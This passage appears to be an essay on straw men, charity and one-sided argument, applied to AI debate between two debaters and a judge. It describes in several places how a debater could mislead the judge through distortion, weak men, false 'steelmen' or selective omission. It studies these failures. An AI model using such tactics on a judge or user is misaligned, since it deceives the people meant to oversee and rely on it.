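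Closing off the argument too early seems enough by itself to make a restatement a straw man. B could politely credit A with a thoughtful proposal to ban all cars, then refute the ban. The audience would reject a plan that A never made, even though A's competence was never questioned. An insult matters because it discourages the audience from checking what A said.

### Who is being fooled

Speakers know what they proposed, so an opponent who misrepresents it can hardly expect to fool them. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) quotes several theorists who conclude that a straw man therefore works only on an onlooker. The linguist Louis de Saussure even says that "no one can be persuaded that she meant something" she did not mean. Casey adds that an onlooker is easier to fool when the person misrepresented is not there to reply. *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) explains that onlookers are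 vulnerable because they can detect a misrepresentation only if they know what the correct representation would be.

Stevens distinguishes the person who distorts a view, the victim whose view it is, and the "fool" who accepts the distortion. In AI debate, one debater can distort the other's view, and the judge can accept the distortion.

AI debate gives the judge some protection that a television audience lacks, because the transcript contains A's own words and A can object in the next turn. But when the number of turns is fixed, nobody can answer a distortion in the last one. The transcript helps only a judge who goes back to it, and the harder the question, the more reason a judge has to rely on the debaters' summaries. Checking the transcript also does not reveal a weak man, because B may have quoted A perfectly. The judge has to see that A's remaining arguments would be enough without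 the one B refuted. Under Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater can win by exposing a flaw in a single argument, the weak man is a legitimate way to win.

Stevens accepts that a straw man is usually aimed at onlookers, but argues that it can also fool the person whose view is misrepresented. She imagines Susan, who quits her job in the early 1970s because of what people would later call sexual harassment. Without that term, she can give her father only a confused account of why she left. He replies that every job has annoying people. Susan cannot explain why this is not what she meant, so she accepts his description and begs for her job back the next day. In another example, Finn once answered his partner's objections to private schooling in detail, but a year later he has forgotten his answers. When his partner says he was only rationalising his snobbery, Finn comes to believe it.

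Stevens thinks adversarial argument makes such cases more likely, because it directs people to look for weaknesses in what the other person says and doesn't oblige them to help that person say it better. Sympathetic listeners can also do this damage. In her example, Susan talks to a kind friend who has never been harassed and interprets the story as one about awkward colleagues. Susan trusts her friend and adopts that interpretation. Stevens considers these straw men worse than the usual kind, because the victim loses sight of their own reasons and nobody is left to defend those reasons.

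Stevens's cases are also a problem for Walton, who wants textual evidence for every charge of misrepresentation. Stevens says that there may be no particular word of Susan's that her father misread. Worse, once Susan agrees with him, she is on record as accepting his version. This can happen especially easily with questions of value, since people often feel that something matters before they can say what it is. If A says that the square "used to belong to people" and B answers that A is being nostalgic, A may agree for want of a better word, and the objection A was trying to express drops out of the discussion. Likewise, if a debater in an AI debate adopts its opponent's description of its own case, this will look to the judge like an admission.

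### Summaries and consequences

A restatement can change the opponent's words and still be fair. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, discusses an example that other researchers constructed for experiments on which straw men people accept. Barbara says that society should support young parents better because having a child means a lot of financial charges. Reporting her as saying that a child can be "a financial weight" is an acceptable paraphrase. Reporting that a child means "financial ruin" exaggerates her claim, and reporting that "it only is about the money" presents the reason she gave as her only reason. Lewiński observes that we can tell the good paraphrases from the bad without knowing what Barbara privately thought. Even if she had admitted in private that it was all about money, she could still object to having that attributed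 to her public argument.

Any summary of a long case leaves things out, and whether an omission matters depends on the criticism that follows. "A wants to close the centre on weekdays, for cleaner air and safer streets" leaves out both exemptions. It is a fair basis for an objection about commuters from the suburbs, whom neither exemption covers, but not for one about disabled drivers, who are exempt. The same summary can therefore be fair in one argument and a straw man in another, so a judge has to read the criticism as well as the summary.

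A critic can also misrepresent an opponent by presenting a consequence of their proposal as something they want, which Hedge's rule forbids. If B objects that A's principle about polluted air would also restrict traffic on the road to the hospital, A can accept this, narrow the principle or deny that the consequence follows. But if B says that A wants to restrict that traffic, A first has to correct this claim.

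In *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (2014), Oswald and Lewiński analyse a real speech in which someone made this switch. In December 2008 Carlo Sommaruga, a member of the Swiss National Council, proposed rehabilitating the Swiss citizens who had fought against Franco in the International Brigades in the 1930s. Most of them had been prosecuted for serving in a foreign army. Oskar Freysinger opposed the motion, citing George Orwell as evidence that the fighters had wanted a Stalinist regime and had been as violent as the fascists. He then asked Sommaruga whether he wanted to rehabilitate people who had fought one totalitarian regime in order to replace it with another.

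Oswald and Lewiński grant that the fighters wanted a Stalinist regime and that Stalinism turned out to be totalitarian. But they argue that this does not mean the fighters wanted totalitarianism, because volunteers in the 1930s could not have known what Stalinism would become. Freysinger presented a fact about the regime as the fighters' aim, then implied that Sommaruga endorsed that aim. Oswald and Lewiński accept that members of opposing parties may be ungenerous to each other, but they object that his interpretation is implausible. Their verdict depends on a historical claim about what people knew at the time, and anyone who thinks the fighters could have known better will reject it. A judge without that historical knowledge could not settle the charge from the transcript.

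### Why listeners miss the switch

Lewiński and Oswald (2013), in *When and how do we deal with straw men?*, separate when a straw man has occurred from why people do not notice it. They explain the second using relevance theory, which holds that listeners favour interpretations that take little effort to reach and seem to tell them something reliable. A speaker can therefore hide a distortion by making the false attribution easy to accept and the information that would expose it hard to call to mind.

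Freysinger relied on Orwell's reputation to make his description of the fighters believable. His question also directed attention to whether Sommaruga would accept the description rather than whether it was correct. He never said that Stalinism was totalitarian, so listeners had to supply that premise themselves to make sense of the question. Oswald and Lewiński suggest that people rarely examine a premise they supply only to understand a sentence.

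B could do something similar by asking, "Why does A think that a man in a wheelchair should have to turn back at the barrier?" To understand the question, a listener has to imagine that A's plan would turn him back. The exemption shows that this is false, but nothing in the question brings it to mind. People also check a message against what they already know, but a listener who has not read A's proposal knows nothing that conflicts with B's version.

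This explanation draws on psychological research into how people evaluate what they hear, but Oswald and Lewiński apply it to a single speech and do not test whether that speech misled anyone in the chamber. It does explain why a judge might miss a distortion even with A's words available, since the judge would have to suspect something before checking them.

### When may a critic read an opponent harshly?

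Lewiński calls his approach to the straw man critique-friendly. It lets a critic choose any interpretation that the context leaves open, including one that makes the opponent's position harder to defend. How generous and precise the interpretation must be depends on the kind of conversation. Lewiński sorts some familiar settings as follows.

| | Precise interpretation expected | Loose interpretation allowed |
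|---|---|---|
| **Critical setting** | Criminal trial, blind academic review | Political debate |
| **Constructive setting** | Doctor's consultation, classroom discussion | Small talk, family dinner |

Whether a reply is a straw man can depend on the setting. If a pupil describes an experiment clumsily, a teacher who attacks the worst thing the pupil could have meant is attacking a straw man, whereas a barrister who does the same to a witness is asking a tough but reasonable question.

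An AI debate clearly belongs in the critical row, since each side is trying to defeat the other, but the basic format doesn't determine the column. If the judge treats it as a political debate, B may stretch A's words a long way before the result counts as a straw man. Much less stretching is legitimate if the instructions set it up as something like a trial. Lewiński does not discuss AI, but on his approach the designers of a debate partly determine how much misrepresentation it contains, because they choose the standard of precision.

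Lewiński's own example of a critic pressing a vague word is a job interview. A candidate to head a university department says he has written a number of books on the topic. A committee member replies that she can find only one with him as sole or first author. He protests that he never claimed to be the sole author of all of them, and mentions co-authored volumes, one in press and one he has finished but not submitted. Each uses a sense of "book" that suits them. Lewiński thinks neither has misrepresented the other, because the word allows both senses. They disagree about which sense the committee should use, and that is worth discussing.

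### Does the fallacy survive if words have no fixed meaning?

More generally, saying that B misrepresented A seems to presuppose that there is a correct representation of A. Many philosophers of language hold that the meanings of ordinary words are underdetermined, meaning that the rules and habits of a language do not settle everything a word covers. Peter Ludlow remarks that, given the same facts, he could truthfully say he has written two, three, six or ten books. W. V. Quine went further and denied that there is any fact about what words mean beyond how people are disposed to use them. If so, the arguer's "real position" that Walton and others speak of may not exist, and an apparent straw man may be only another permissible reading.

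Lewiński raises this objection against his own field, but he does not conclude that there are no straw men. In his example, someone says they won't return to a restaurant because the food was bland and expensive, and a companion answers that they didn't find it inedible. "Bland" is vague, but no reasonable way of making it precise turns it into "inedible". A word can have many acceptable interpretations and still exclude others. When A says that the closure would make the streets safer, A might mean fewer deaths, fewer collisions or less frightened pedestrians. A cannot mean that nobody would ever be hurt again, and B can see that without a theory of what "safer" really means.

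The range of acceptable interpretations also narrows as people talk. If B asks which sense A intends and A answers "fewer deaths", B may no longer answer A by refuting the claim about collisions. Lewiński thinks a good argument often produces clear meanings rather than requiring them at the start. A critic who questions a vague phrase may therefore help, provided the critic then uses the clarified meaning. Walton can accept this with little change to his account. He already allows conditional verdicts where the evidence is unclear, and he could drop the word "real" and ask only what A's words can fairly commit A to.

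The objection also doesn't apply to the weak man or the hollow man. A critic who uses a weak man represents the argument correctly but exaggerates what refuting it proves. A hollow man is a view that nobody holds, so there are no words to interpret.

The objection has most force for words that express values, such as "fair" or "liveable". Suppose A calls the closure fair because everyone would breathe cleaner air, and B thinks that under a fair plan suburban drivers must not lose more than others. B may argue that A is using the word badly, and Lewiński counts such disputes over how people ought to use a word as legitimate. But if A grants that suburban drivers would lose more, B may not tell the judge that A "admits the plan is unfair". This describes A's concession in B's terms and makes A seem to have accepted B's definition. Lewiński gives a similar pair of replies to the job candidate.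 A committee member may say that at this university only published books count. But a member who claims to have written some 237 books, because the candidate counts any written text as a book, attributes to the candidate a definition he never used.

The objection therefore narrows the fallacy to cases in which the critic chose a meaning that the opponent's words, or a later clarification, had excluded. Choosing one of several meanings that the opponent left open no longer counts as a straw man. Such choices are more common in questions of value, because the meaning of their central words is often disputed.

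### Telling a paraphrase from a straw man

Suppose B says, "A would keep drivers out of the centre for the sake of cleaner air." A reader can ask several questions to judge whether this is fair.

- Which of A's words support it? B should be able to point to a sentence of A's, or to something that a sentence plainly implies. If B attributes the view to "some people", the reader can ask who they are.
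- Has B reported a consequence as an aim? The phrase "for the sake of cleaner air" passes, because A gave that reason. "For the sake of punishing the suburbs" would not.
- Does B's objection still work when the missing details are put back? B has left out the weekends and the exemptions. An objection about people who commute on Tuesdays survives their return, but an objection about weekend visitors does not.
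- Did A leave this meaning open? If "drivers" could include taxi drivers, B may press the point until A says that the plan covers only private cars.
- What does B claim to have refuted? B's sentence does not mention safety. If B shows that the air would be no cleaner, B has answered one of A's reasons and cannot yet say that the proposal has failed.
- Would someone who had heard only B be surprised by A's own proposal? Probably a little, on learning that the centre would be open to everyone at weekends. If B's next point depends on their not knowing that, B is attacking a straw man.

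## How much charity does an arguer owe an opponent?

A's words rule out some restatements but often allow more than one. "Safer" streets, for instance, could mean streets with fewer deaths or streets with fewer collisions, and one claim may be much easier for A to defend than the other. Under the principle of charity, B should prefer a reading that makes A reasonable. Philosophers use that name for two principles, one about understanding language at all and one about reconstructing arguments. The reasons for the first do not automatically support the second.

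### Charity as a condition of understanding

The philosopher Neil Wilson introduced the term "principle of charity" in 1959, in a paper about how names refer to people. He imagines a man called Charles who makes five statements about someone he calls Caesar. Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute, a Latin construction, and married Boadicea. To work out whom Charles means, Wilson picks the individual who makes the most statements true. Julius Caesar fits the first three and, to judge by his prose, the fourth. Boadicea's husband, a British king named Prasutagus, fits only the last. So Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

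W. V. Quine applied the idea to a translator who meets an unknown language without a dictionary. If a translation has the speakers asserting something absurd, he thought, the translator has probably made a mistake. Donald Davidson went further and argued that interpretation requires charity. An interpreter has to know what a speaker believes to tell what their sentences mean, but cannot know those beliefs without understanding the sentences. Davidson's solution is to assume that speakers are mostly right about what is around them. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* (2012) recounts Davidson's example of Kurt, who accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. An English speaker who assumes that Kurt can recognise rain can work out what the sentence means. Kurt may sometimes be wrong, but the interpreter can identify his mistakes only after counting him right about most things.

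Richard Grandy proposed a rival to the principle of charity in 1973, the principle of humanity. An interpreter who follows it assumes that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world, and attributes to the speaker whatever the interpreter would believe in the same circumstances, mistakes included. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. An interpreter who only tried to make Paul's statement true would take him to mean the man in the garden. An interpreter who followed Grandy's principle would take him to mean the man in front of him and to be mistaken about both the drink and the profession, because that explains why Paul said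 it.

B could face the same choice. Suppose A says that the air in the centre breaks the legal limit, relying on readings that the city has since corrected. B could make A's statement true by taking it to be about the ring road, where the air does break the limit. But B does better to attribute the false belief to A, because only then can B tell A about the correction.

### Why the first principle does not prove the second

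Trudy Govier argues in *A New Approach to Charity* (1987) that even if Davidson is right that B has to be charitable to understand A at all, it does not follow that B owes A's argument a generous reading. A and B already share a language. When B wonders whether "residents" means people who live in the centre, B is unsure of one word in a conversation B otherwise follows. A harsh reading of that word may be unfair, but B will still understand what A is talking about. Quine had treated conversation with a neighbour as a mild case of translating an unknown language. Govier agrees that the two differ only in degree, but small differences can add up to a large one.

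Davidson's principle also concerns most of what a person believes, so the person may still be wrong about any one thing. A and B can agree about thousands of matters while A is wrong about the air. They are arguing about something they disagree on, so B cannot decide how to read A by assuming that A is right. Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, separates the two principles on similar grounds, since arguers can take a shared language and many background beliefs for granted, but not the claim in dispute.

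Even translators do not need the most generous version of charity. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, whom Govier follows here, listed five versions, from "do not assume in advance that people are irrational" to "never interpret people as irrational", and rejected the two strongest. In one of their examples, Hegel says that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. Hegel meant the contradiction, so a translator who removes it has not taken him seriously. Govier fears that if we read other cultures this charitably, we will look for others and "find only ourselves".

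### Three sizes of charity

B therefore needs separate reasons for being charitable to A's argument, and the more charity they are meant to justify, the better they must be. Michael Scriven gave the argumentative principle its classic form in his textbook *Reasoning* (1976), where he told critics to make the best possible interpretation of what they study. Govier shows in *On Adler On Charity* (1982) that "the best interpretation" can mean three things. B could apply each meaning to A's remark that the closure would make the streets safer.

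- **Truistic charity** means interpreting well. B pays attention to context, irony and qualifications, and so notices that A is talking about weekdays in the centre. Nobody objects to this.
- **Modest charity**, which Govier later called moderate charity, applies when A's words support several readings equally. B then chooses the one that gives A the best argument. If "safer" could equally mean fewer deaths or fewer collisions, B takes whichever A can better support.
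- **Strong charity** means getting the best possible argument out of the passage, even if B has to add, drop or change premises. B might add that fewer injuries would save the health service money, although A never mentioned money.

Govier defends only the moderate version. Ralph Johnson had already complained that Scriven's advice went too far. He called it "welfare" rather than charity, because it expected the critic to fill in an argument that someone else had only outlined.

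### Truth, efficiency and respect

Strong charity is easiest to justify when the aim is to find out what is true. In *Why Be Charitable?* (1982), Adler borrows Karl Popper's idea that people learn most from severe tests. If B refutes a clumsy version of A's argument, a better version may survive and nobody has learned much about whether the city should close its centre, whereas refuting the strongest version casts doubt on the whole line of reasoning. Adler does not think this justifies unlimited charity, because inquirers would be swamped if they had to consider every implausible view, and people in everyday life have other demands on their time.

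Govier replies that Adler applies charity at the wrong stage. Adler writes as if B already had A's argument and only had to choose between a weak and a strong statement of it, but B has sentences that could express several different arguments. If B replaces A's premises with better ones and finds that they support the closure, B has learned something about B's own premises. And if B only wants the truth about city centres, studying A's argument is an inefficient way to find it, unless A is an expert. Govier accepts strong charity for someone interested only in whether a conclusion is true, but she calls it "manipulative and condescending" as a way of finding out what another person thinks.

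This disagreement matters for AI debate, where the judge wants the right answer and also relies on each debater's account of the other. Adler gives B a good reason to show the judge the best arguments for the closure, but no reason to say that A made them.

Scriven also argued that charity is practical, because an opponent can easily repair a badly stated argument and a critic who attacked the bad version will then have to start again. Stevens and Govier both recognize that this reason holds only when the opponent is present and quick enough to make the repair. If the opponent is absent and the critic is addressing their own audience, the critic may do best by choosing an unsympathetic reading and moving on quickly. A debater therefore has little reason, on grounds of efficiency, to be charitable in the final turn of an AI debate, when the opponent can no longer reply.

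Stevens looks for a reason for charity that does not depend on what B wants. On her account, anyone who starts an argument with someone at least pretends to treat them as an equal with reasons worth weighing. If B then makes no real effort to find out A's reasons, B accepts A's good faith without returning it. Stevens calls this humiliating and thinks it wrong even if it has no further consequences. She also argues that it does harm, because people who discover that nobody tried to understand them feel that their community does not value them. They may also lose influence over a decision that affects them, much as if they had been allowed to vote but their vote was not counted.

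Stevens defends a stronger form of charity than Govier does. B should assume that A has reasons from A's own point of view, and that this point of view has some merit. Asking A to clarify is often not enough, because A may be unable to put the point any better, or B may not notice that a second reading exists. People find flaws more easily in arguments for conclusions they reject, so Stevens thinks B can argue sincerely, read A in the way that comes naturally, and still be too uncharitable.

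Govier had argued that ethics can count against a charitable reading. Her example is a newspaper column about the Soviet boycott of the 1984 Olympics, in which William Gold wrote that the nuclear weapons then in place "will not disappear". He might have meant that they would not disappear in the next decade or two, or that they never would. A charitable critic would choose the modest claim, but readers might accept that claim and come away believing the bold one. Govier thinks that a critic with a large audience ought to point out the ambiguity instead of quietly resolving it in Gold's favour. Stevens can allow for this, since other moral considerations can outweigh the duty she defends. But the example shows that B may owe something to the people listening as well as to A.

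Govier's own justification is more modest than any of these. People who argue normally presume that others are trying to support claims they believe with reasons they consider good. B can presume this without supposing that A has succeeded, and the presumption no longer holds when A is plainly trying to manipulate. This justification supports only moderate charity.

It is less clear how an argument from respect applies to AI debaters. It is at best doubtful that one model can humiliate another, and in later work Stevens expressly sets aside arguments that AI systems offer to people. But AI debaters often argue for positions that people hold. A judge who hears a poor version of the case for the closure may decide against its supporters without considering their reasons, the harm Stevens describes in the example of the uncounted vote.

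### The paradox of charity

Lewiński objects that all these accounts describe one arguer and one interpreter, whereas an argument has two sides, and being charitable to one can mean being uncharitable to the other. In his example, a graduate student says that the weekend wasn't so bad because some of the students got a ticket for a sold-out concert. A friend asks how many "some" means. In ordinary conversation it usually means at least three, but in logic one is enough. If only one student got in, an observer who reads "some" generously will say that the claim holds and that a critic who demanded three tickets attacked a straw man. An observer who is generous to the critic will say that the objection was fair and the claim fails.

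It is also unclear which interpretation is the generous one. Suppose someone says, "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means someone who has lied at least once, the premise is easy to prove but gives hardly any reason for distrust. If it means a habitual liar, the premise gives a much better reason but is harder to prove. A critic who tries to take the argument at its strongest still has to choose between the premise that is easier to prove and the one that better supports the conclusion.

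Lewiński excuses the arguers from charity and asks it only of the analyst who evaluates the discussion, as a last resort. B's job is to test A's standpoint, and the test would be less useful if B passed over weak points out of politeness, so B may start with the easiest objection that a plausible reading allows. The analyst looks first for an unequivocal reading, then for one that both parties accept, and then, if the parties cannot be consulted, for one that is fair to both. If doubt remains, the analyst favours the person defending the claim in constructive settings and the critic in critical ones. Lewiński thinks this also discourages deliberate vagueness, which lets people suggest something bold and retreat to something modest when challenged.

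A judge in an AI debate is in the analyst's position, and the discussion is a critical one. Under Lewiński's rule, the judge would resolve any lasting ambiguity in a debater's proposal in the opponent's favour. Debaters would then have a reason to speak precisely, but also a reason to refuse to agree on what a word means whenever the ambiguity helps them. The rule therefore works only if the judge first looks hard for an agreed meaning.

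In *The Dialectical Principle of Charity*, Pruś and Sikora (2023) propose steps that participants take during an argument to check that they understand each other and that no cognitive bias is misleading them. The student with the concert ticket, for example, can answer the friend's question and so remove the ambiguity that called for charity. These steps do not help when the parties are unwilling to agree, which is the situation that worries Lewiński.

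Stevens responds to Lewiński by asking when this kind of contest is acceptable. She grants that arguers in the roles of attacker and defender owe each other little charity beyond avoiding implausible readings. But she thinks the contest sorts good reasons from bad ones only if both parties care somewhat more about the truth than about winning and are about equally able to argue. Otherwise the more skilful party wins, regardless of whose reasons are better. People who can influence what kind of conversation they are having are therefore also responsible for that choice, and should sometimes deliberate together instead of competing. AI debate can meet the condition of equal ability by using two copies of one model, but it cannot meet the condition about truth.

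Lewiński's paradox is also limited to words whose meaning the parties still dispute. Once A has clarified a word, B may say that the word was misleading or that A has changed position, but either charge depends on B reporting the clarification correctly.

### Stronger demands

Some people expect a critic to do more than choose fairly between the readings that an opponent's words allow. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out one such standard in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), crediting it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Under what Dennett calls Rapoport's rules, a critic must first restate the opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent thanks the critic and wishes they had put it that way. The critic must then list any points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything learned from the opponent. The critic may object only after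 these steps.

B could follow these rules by explaining why A cares about both air and safety, agreeing that the city should obey its own legal limits, and acknowledging that A taught B how often the centre exceeds them. A judge who heard all this would be hard to mislead about A's view. However, A's gratitude is an imperfect test of accuracy, because people may be most grateful for a version of their view that is better than the one they gave. A competitor may also withhold thanks from an accurate restatement, which is a problem for any debate protocol that relies on the opponent's assent.

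The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, in response to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In Caplan's version, someone joins a chat room with several people who sincerely hold an opposing view. Others who hold that view question the group and vote on who the impostor is. B would pass by arguing for the closure so well that its supporters could not pick B out.

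This test shows how well B understands the supporters of the closure, but not what B will do in a particular debate. B could pass and later misrepresent A, and having passed would probably make B more skilful at it. B could also pass with a speech that fits most supporters but not A. If most of them want no exemption for residents, B will sound authentic by saying so, but would still be wrong to attribute that position to A.

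A critic who steelmans goes beyond both standards by making the opponent's view stronger than the opponent made it. The usual reason for doing this is Adler's argument about severe tests, and steelmanning can produce a better discussion. If A argues badly that the closure would help the shops, and B knows of better evidence for the same claim, B can mention that evidence and answer it. The audience then learns more than it would from a refutation of A's argument alone.

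A "stronger" reading can be either bolder or more defensible, though, and a debater can exploit the ambiguity. Lewiński's example is the remark that mathematicians are boring. Adler's search for a severe test suggests reading it as a claim about all mathematicians, while a critic who wants the most defensible reading will take it to mean only some. B can use the bolder kind of reading to build a straw man while claiming to be generous: "To be fair to A, the strongest version of the plan would close the centre every day, since air quality matters at weekends too." This version follows more consistently from A's argument about air, but it is easier to attack because it shuts out weekend visitors whom A's plan would admit.

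### When improvement misrepresents

Sincere improvements to an argument can misrepresent people too. Aikin and Casey call the improved version an iron man, and in *Don't Feed The Trolls* they describe how it can wrong a third person. In a 2012 television interview, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to all tax rises fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor wrongly denied that Reagan ever had, and his spokesperson interrupted to say that Stahl was wrong. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that tax rates were much lower when Reagan's cuts had taken effect than when he took office. That is a better claim, but Cantor hadn't made it and Stahl hadn't asked about it. By improving Cantor's position, the blogger made Stahl look dishonest when she had been accurate.

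Aikin and Casey do not condemn every iron man. They approve of a teacher who takes a student's rough objection to John Rawls and restates it as a more developed one, because the student learns how to improve it. They object in four kinds of case:

- the improved argument is still unlikely to be relevant or successful;
- there are more pressing matters and not enough time for them;
- taking the speaker seriously will only encourage more bad arguments;
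- the improvement makes earlier critics look as though they attacked a straw man.

The last of these concerns accuracy and matters most to a judge deciding whether a criticism succeeded. The other three mostly concern time and the quality of future discussion, and a debate with a fixed number of turns has to compromise on both.

Improving an opponent's argument can also misrepresent the opponent. Govier made this objection to strong charity, and Rob Bensinger made a related objection to steelmanning in a 2022 LessWrong post. He regards steelmanning as a niche skill and thinks that people in most disagreements should aim to pass each other's ideological Turing tests. Critics build a steelman from what they find plausible, so the result may be their own reasoning attached to the opponent's conclusion. In the city centre dispute, suppose A thinks that a public square should belong to everyone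 and that driving through it is a kind of trespass. B finds this obscure and substitutes what B considers A's best argument, that pedestrians spend more money than drivers. The economic argument may well be better, but the judge will now weigh spending against convenience, and nobody will consider whether the square should belong to everyone.

Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, calls what B did egocentric charity, which means looking for a reading that is strong from the interpreter's own point of view. She contrasts it with emic charity, in which the interpreter tries to see why the argument looks strong to the person making it. (In linguistics and anthropology, an emic description explains a practice as its participants see it.) Emic charity has much in common with Grandy's principle of humanity, and it would lead B to the idea of trespass. Stevens thinks emic charity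 is also insufficient, because an interpreter can understand why something seems like a reason to A without asking whether it is one. She recommends combining the two, for instance by first working out A's point of view and then looking for what in it B could recognise as a reason.

Stevens also reports two political dangers that another philosopher, Lockard, has described. Members of a majority may charitably turn a minority's argument into something familiar, and that version may then replace the original in public discussion. People may also demand charity to avoid answering criticism. If A replies to every objection by telling B to be more charitable, B must either repair A's argument or look mean. A duty of fair representation should therefore not require B to make A's argument succeed.

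### A standard for fair representation

The following five conditions draw on the work of Walton, Govier, Lewiński, Stevens, and Aikin and Casey, none of whom states them as a set. Together they make up the fair-representation standard. A speaker represents an opponent's view fairly if:

1. every claim that the speaker attributes to the opponent traces to something the opponent said;
2. the restatement keeps the scope, strength and qualifications of what the opponent said;
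3. the speaker fills gaps and resolves ambiguities with the reading that best fits the opponent's words;
4. the speaker labels any improvement as the speaker's own;
5. the speaker does not present the refutation of one argument as the refutation of the whole case.

The third condition requires truistic charity, but leaves open what B should do when two readings fit equally well. Govier would have B choose the reading that gives the better argument, and Lewiński would let B choose the one that is easier to attack. B can satisfy both by saying that there are two readings before attacking one of them. This does not weaken B's objection, and the judge learns that A may have meant something else. The standard does not require B to earn A's thanks or, as Stevens does, to agree that A's view has merit.

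Suppose B tells the judge: "A would close the centre to cars on weekdays, because no street with air pollution above the legal limit should carry any traffic. A's best argument is that this would save the health service money. But cleaner buses would bring pollution within the limit and save just as much, so there is no case for the closure."

On the first condition, the weekday closure and the worry about illegal air pollution both come from what A said. The point about the health service does not, because A's two reasons were air quality and safer streets, and neither is about money.

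Checking B's version against the second condition reveals two changes. A proposed to exclude private cars, but B widened this to cars and left out A's exemptions for residents and disabled drivers. Neither change affects B's point about buses, which would be equally good or bad against A's actual proposal. They would matter if B went on to object on behalf of disabled drivers.

The third condition applies to the unstated principle that B supplies to get from air pollution above the legal limit to closing the streets. The principle B chose conflicts with A's exemptions, which would let residents keep driving there. A weaker principle, that a city should restrict traffic wherever the air breaks the limit, fits everything A said.

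B also fails the fourth condition. The argument about the health service may be a good one, and B is allowed to raise it and answer it, but B has to say that A could have argued this, not that A did. The distinction matters to the verdict here because B's reply to the invented argument looks like a reply to A's best point.

Finally, B breaks the fifth condition with a weak man. B discusses buses, does not mention safety, and then concludes that there is no case for the closure.

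B could meet the standard without conceding anything: "A would close the centre to private cars on weekdays, with exemptions for residents and disabled drivers, because air pollution there exceeds the legal limit and because the streets would be safer. A seems to assume that a city should restrict traffic wherever pollution exceeds the limit. A could also have argued that the closure would save the health service money. Cleaner buses would deal with the pollution and save as much. But they don't address safety, where I think A's forecast is wrong." The objection about buses is as strong as before, but B can no longer claim that it answers A's whole case, and now has to give the judge a reason to doubt that the streets would be safer.

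## Is it unfair to argue only one side?

A speaker can meet the fair-representation standard in every sentence and still give a judge the wrong idea of an opponent's case. Suppose B says: "A's evidence about the shops comes from a single street. A has already moved the boundary once. A accepts that people who drive in from the suburbs would spend longer travelling." Suppose all of this is true, and B stops there without claiming to have refuted anything. Someone who hears only B will conclude that the closure has few benefits, because B has said nothing about air or safety. B has given a one-sided argument, which presents only the considerations that favour the speaker's position. Theorists disagree about whether B has done anything wrong.

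### Where bias is a fault

In *One-Sided Arguments* (1999), Walton defines bias as one-sided advocacy of a point of view. He regards bias as normal in advocacy and thinks critics should condemn it only when the exchange is supposed to be balanced and two-sided. This view follows from his sorting of dialogues into types. Bart Verheij explains in his *Book review* (2001) of three of Walton's works that Walton also uses these types to judge whether an argument is good.

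On this account, a leaflet from supporters of the closure may leave out the shops, because readers expect a campaign leaflet to argue one side. The city's transport officer would be wrong to put the same sentences in a briefing for councillors, because the councillors rely on the briefing for both sides.

The account seems to excuse AI debaters, since everyone knows that each argues for its own answer. But Irving and colleagues intend people to question the system after training without running a debate. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their city should close its centre expects something like the officer's briefing. If the system has learned to leave out whatever counts against its answer, that is a fault in this setting, though Walton would tolerate it in training.

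Walton's condition also applies to each speech and to the debate as a whole. Each speech is one-sided, but the debate is supposed to be balanced, and a judge needs it to be. So whether B may leave out air and safety depends on whether A will bring them up.

### Selection as strategy

Pragma-dialecticians approached selection differently. In the late 1970s, lawyers and policy-makers asked them what an ideal model could show about how people argue in court or in politics, and they had no good answer. Van Eemeren (2017), in *Argumentation Theory and Argumentative Practices*, describes how he and Peter Houtlosser dealt with part of the problem in the late 1990s. They assumed that anyone who defends a standpoint wants to be both effective and reasonable, and called the effort to balance these aims strategic manoeuvring.

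Arguers manoeuvre by choosing which points to raise, adapting them to the audience and deciding how to present them. B does all three by talking about trade to a judge who owns a shop and describing the closure as "shutting" the centre. None of this is wrong in itself, but a manoeuvre derails and becomes a fallacy when the wish to persuade leads the speaker to break a rule for critical discussion.

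B's three sentences break none of the ten rules, but arguing selectively can lead B to break one later. If A successfully defends the closure on grounds of air quality and B still announces that A's defence has failed, B breaks the concluding rule. Until then, the theory makes A responsible for raising what B left out, which works only if A is present and has another turn to speak. Pragma-dialecticians recognise this difficulty, and treat a speech or an article as an implicit discussion whose author has to take account of absent critics.

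Pragma-dialecticians also disagree with Walton about how the setting affects the norms of argument. Walton gives each type of dialogue its own norms, so what counts as a fault changes between a briefing and a campaign. Pragma-dialecticians compare every kind of exchange with the critical discussion, and treat the conventions of a courtroom or a parliament as limits on how people may manoeuvre. They could therefore accept that contestants select their material freely and still call a contest a poor way to resolve a disagreement.

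### A duty to answer objections

Ralph Johnson expects arguers to raise some of the other side's points themselves. He divides an argument into an "illative core", the premises and the conclusion they support, and a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer answers objections and deals with alternative positions. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), Johnson traces the idea to teaching logic in the late 1960s, when the textbooks defined a good argument as a valid one with true premises. But most public questions have good arguments on both sides, and a writer who ignores the opposing ones will not rationally persuade anyone who knows them.

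His example of someone who meets the duty is John Stuart Mill, who defends freedom of expression in *On Liberty*. Mill claims that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. He then considers the objection that a government assumes no more infallibility when it forbids the spread of error than when it does anything else on its own judgement. Mill states the objection at length and answers it, although no particular opponent had put it to him.

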